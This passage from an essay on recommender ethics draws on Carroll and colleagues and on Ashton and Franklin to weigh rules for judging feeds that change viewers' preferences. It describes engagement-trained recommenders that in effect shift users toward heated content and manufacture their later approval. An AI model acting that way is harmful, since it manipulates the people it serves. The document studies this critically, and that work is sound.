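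Sugden's point suggests that the objection applies to a service that ranks calm clips higher for everyone because 70% of survey respondents wanted it, which is paternalistic towards the other 30%. It doesn't apply when a viewer asks for that ranking, because the service is then working for her. Engagement ranking isn't neutral either, since any feed has to put something first, and ranking by engagement relies on a contestable assumption about what clicks mean.

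We can also call recommendations exploitative without claiming that anyone has the right to overrule the viewer. We can say that a casino takes advantage of a gambler without thinking that anyone should lock him out. Similarly, a critic can object to what a service promotes and still defend the viewer's freedom to search for it.

### When the viewer changes her mind

So far the viewer has had conflicting judgements about the same clips, but the feed may also change her judgements. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this with a decision process in which each state of mind has its own reward function. That function scores everything the system might do, including what it does when the person is in a different state of mind. In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he now wants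 never to see, even if he were to become a believer, although as a believer he would always want to see them.

Now suppose a viewer initially values a calm clip at 1 and a heated one at −10. After watching a heated clip, she values heated clips at 10 and calm ones at −10. Watching a calm clip reverses the change. (These values are a tenth of those in Carroll and colleagues' examples.) The table compares showing her four calm clips with showing her four heated ones.

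| Rule | Whose values count | Calm feed | Heated feed | Better feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Hers before the first clip, throughout | 4 | −40 | Calm |
| Current | Hers just before each clip | 4 | 20 | Heated |
| Final | Hers after the last clip, throughout | 4 | 40 | Heated |
| Unanimous | Both sets, with the calm feed as the default | Default | Worse by her old values | Calm |

Under the current rule, she loses 10 on the first heated clip and gains 10 on each of the next three. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement in effect follow this rule. With only two clips, the rule would favour the calm feed by 2 to 0, because the gain on the second heated clip would only offset the loss on the first. The final rule favours the heated feed even for a single clip. It lets the service change her in any way, provided she is pleased with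 the result.

Judging by the viewer's initial values can lock her in, although it seems safer. If she arrives already fond of heated clips, a recommender following this rule will keep serving them even after she has changed her mind for reasons of her own. The rule can also push people into lives they will dislike. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would make him a poet and keep him in that life.

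The unanimous rule allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of values the person might come to hold. Among the policies that pass, it excludes a policy if another is better by one set of values and no worse by the others. Carroll and colleagues relate this to a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argued that a nudge needs the person's approval both before and after, since the nudge may have manufactured the later approval.

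A recommender, however, has to show something. The unanimous rule favored the calm feed only because it was the default. If the heated feed had been the default, switching to calm clips would have been worse by her changed values, and the rule would have kept the heated feed. The rule therefore keeps whichever feed was there first, which on most large services is the one ranked by engagement.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, including one based on how people's values would have developed naturally, much like Carroll's earlier penalty for unsafe shifts. Each rule either permits influence that seems wrong in some case or is so cautious that it permits almost none. They explain part of the difficulty with a second example that has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once energised, she wants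 the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would approve of the trainer but not of the conspiracy feed, yet any rule that uses only the numbers must treat both the same way.

### Asking about the change itself

Diana could have settled the matter by telling the trainer in advance to ignore her when she is tired. Ashton and Franklin (2022) propose in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that recommenders learn this kind of information. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish she liked them. People also have preferences about how they change. A viewer might be glad to become interested in local politics through good reporting but not through a month of insults.

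Ashton and Franklin argue that penalizing preference shifts does not account for this distinction, because some shifts are welcome and no causal analysis can identify which. Their ideal recommender would predict how an item would change a viewer and ask for her consent before showing it, much as film ratings warn people about a film's content. It could also tell her what preferences it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether they are real or passing.

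This would help distinguish Diana from Bob, but a recommender that can change preferences may also be able to change meta-preferences, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. A service could first persuade a viewer that staying angry about politics is a civic duty and then, with her full consent, make her angrier. Ashton and Franklin regard meta-preferences as more stable than ordinary ones, since a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. Carroll and colleagues cite a related argument by the economist David George, that second-order preferences can still support a judgement about welfare as long as they don't change together with first-order ones. Nobody has measured whether using a feed for months changes both together. A service could reduce the risk by recording a viewer's wishes before she starts using the feed and delaying any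 change to them, but this would repeat the lock-in problem in a milder form.

Consent also requires a forecast of how the clips will affect the viewer overall, which no service can yet make. One clip probably changes her very little, so she could agree to each of 500 clips and still object to their combined effect on her. A guilty pleasure doesn't always call for action either, because, as Ashton and Franklin point out, someone can have one without wanting to lose it.

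Researchers usually idealise preferences by imagining the person calm, informed and unhurried. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that wanting to be guided by one's calm self is also a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. If the viewer would slightly prefer not to enjoy heated clips but enjoys them enormously, removing them might serve her badly.

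### What remains of the charge

If reflection has only some authority, a service doesn't wrong a viewer every time she finishes a clip she would reject on reflection. Other versions of the exploitation charge depend much less on reflection. If misleading titles hold her attention, or the service has filtered out everything calm, a critic can point to missing information or options without ranking her judgements. If she has pressed "not interested" or set a limit and the service works around it, she has already shown by her actions which of her wishes should govern.

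The charge of exploitation can also hold after a viewer's preferences change. She may approve of the change afterwards, but the feed helped to produce that approval. It therefore doesn't refute the charge if she would have refused the change beforehand and the recommendation policy favoured it because it made her easier to engage. If she would have welcomed the change both before and after, the company may have profited from it without exploiting her.

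If a viewer's preferences stay fixed, the charge of exploitation depends on how much weight her reflective judgement gets relative to her choice. Suppose each clip she finishes scores 1 by her choice, and by her reflective judgement scores −1 if she would reject it and 1 otherwise. If reflection has weight α and choice has weight 1 − α, a finished clip she would reject is worth 1 − 2α, and any other finished clip is worth 1. In the example that introduced r(π), she finished 50 of 100 random clips and would have rejected 10 of those, for a total of 50 − 20α. Under the exploitative ranking, she finished 90 and would have rejected 45, for a total of 90 − 90α. The ranking leaves her worse off than random clips only if α is above 4/7, or about 57%. Someone who weights reflection and choice equally would therefore have to conclude that the ranking helped her, even though she would have rejected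 half the clips she finished.

However, random clips are a poor alternative to compare against. The ranking that had only a proxy error also led her to finish 90 clips, but she would have rejected just 18 of them, so its total is 90 − 36α. The exploitative ranking scores lower for any α above zero. So if a service could keep people watching as much with fewer clips they would reject, giving reflection even a little weight is enough to fault the service for not doing so. If the calmer feed would greatly reduce the viewing that people freely choose, the critic has to argue that reflection deserves much more weight.
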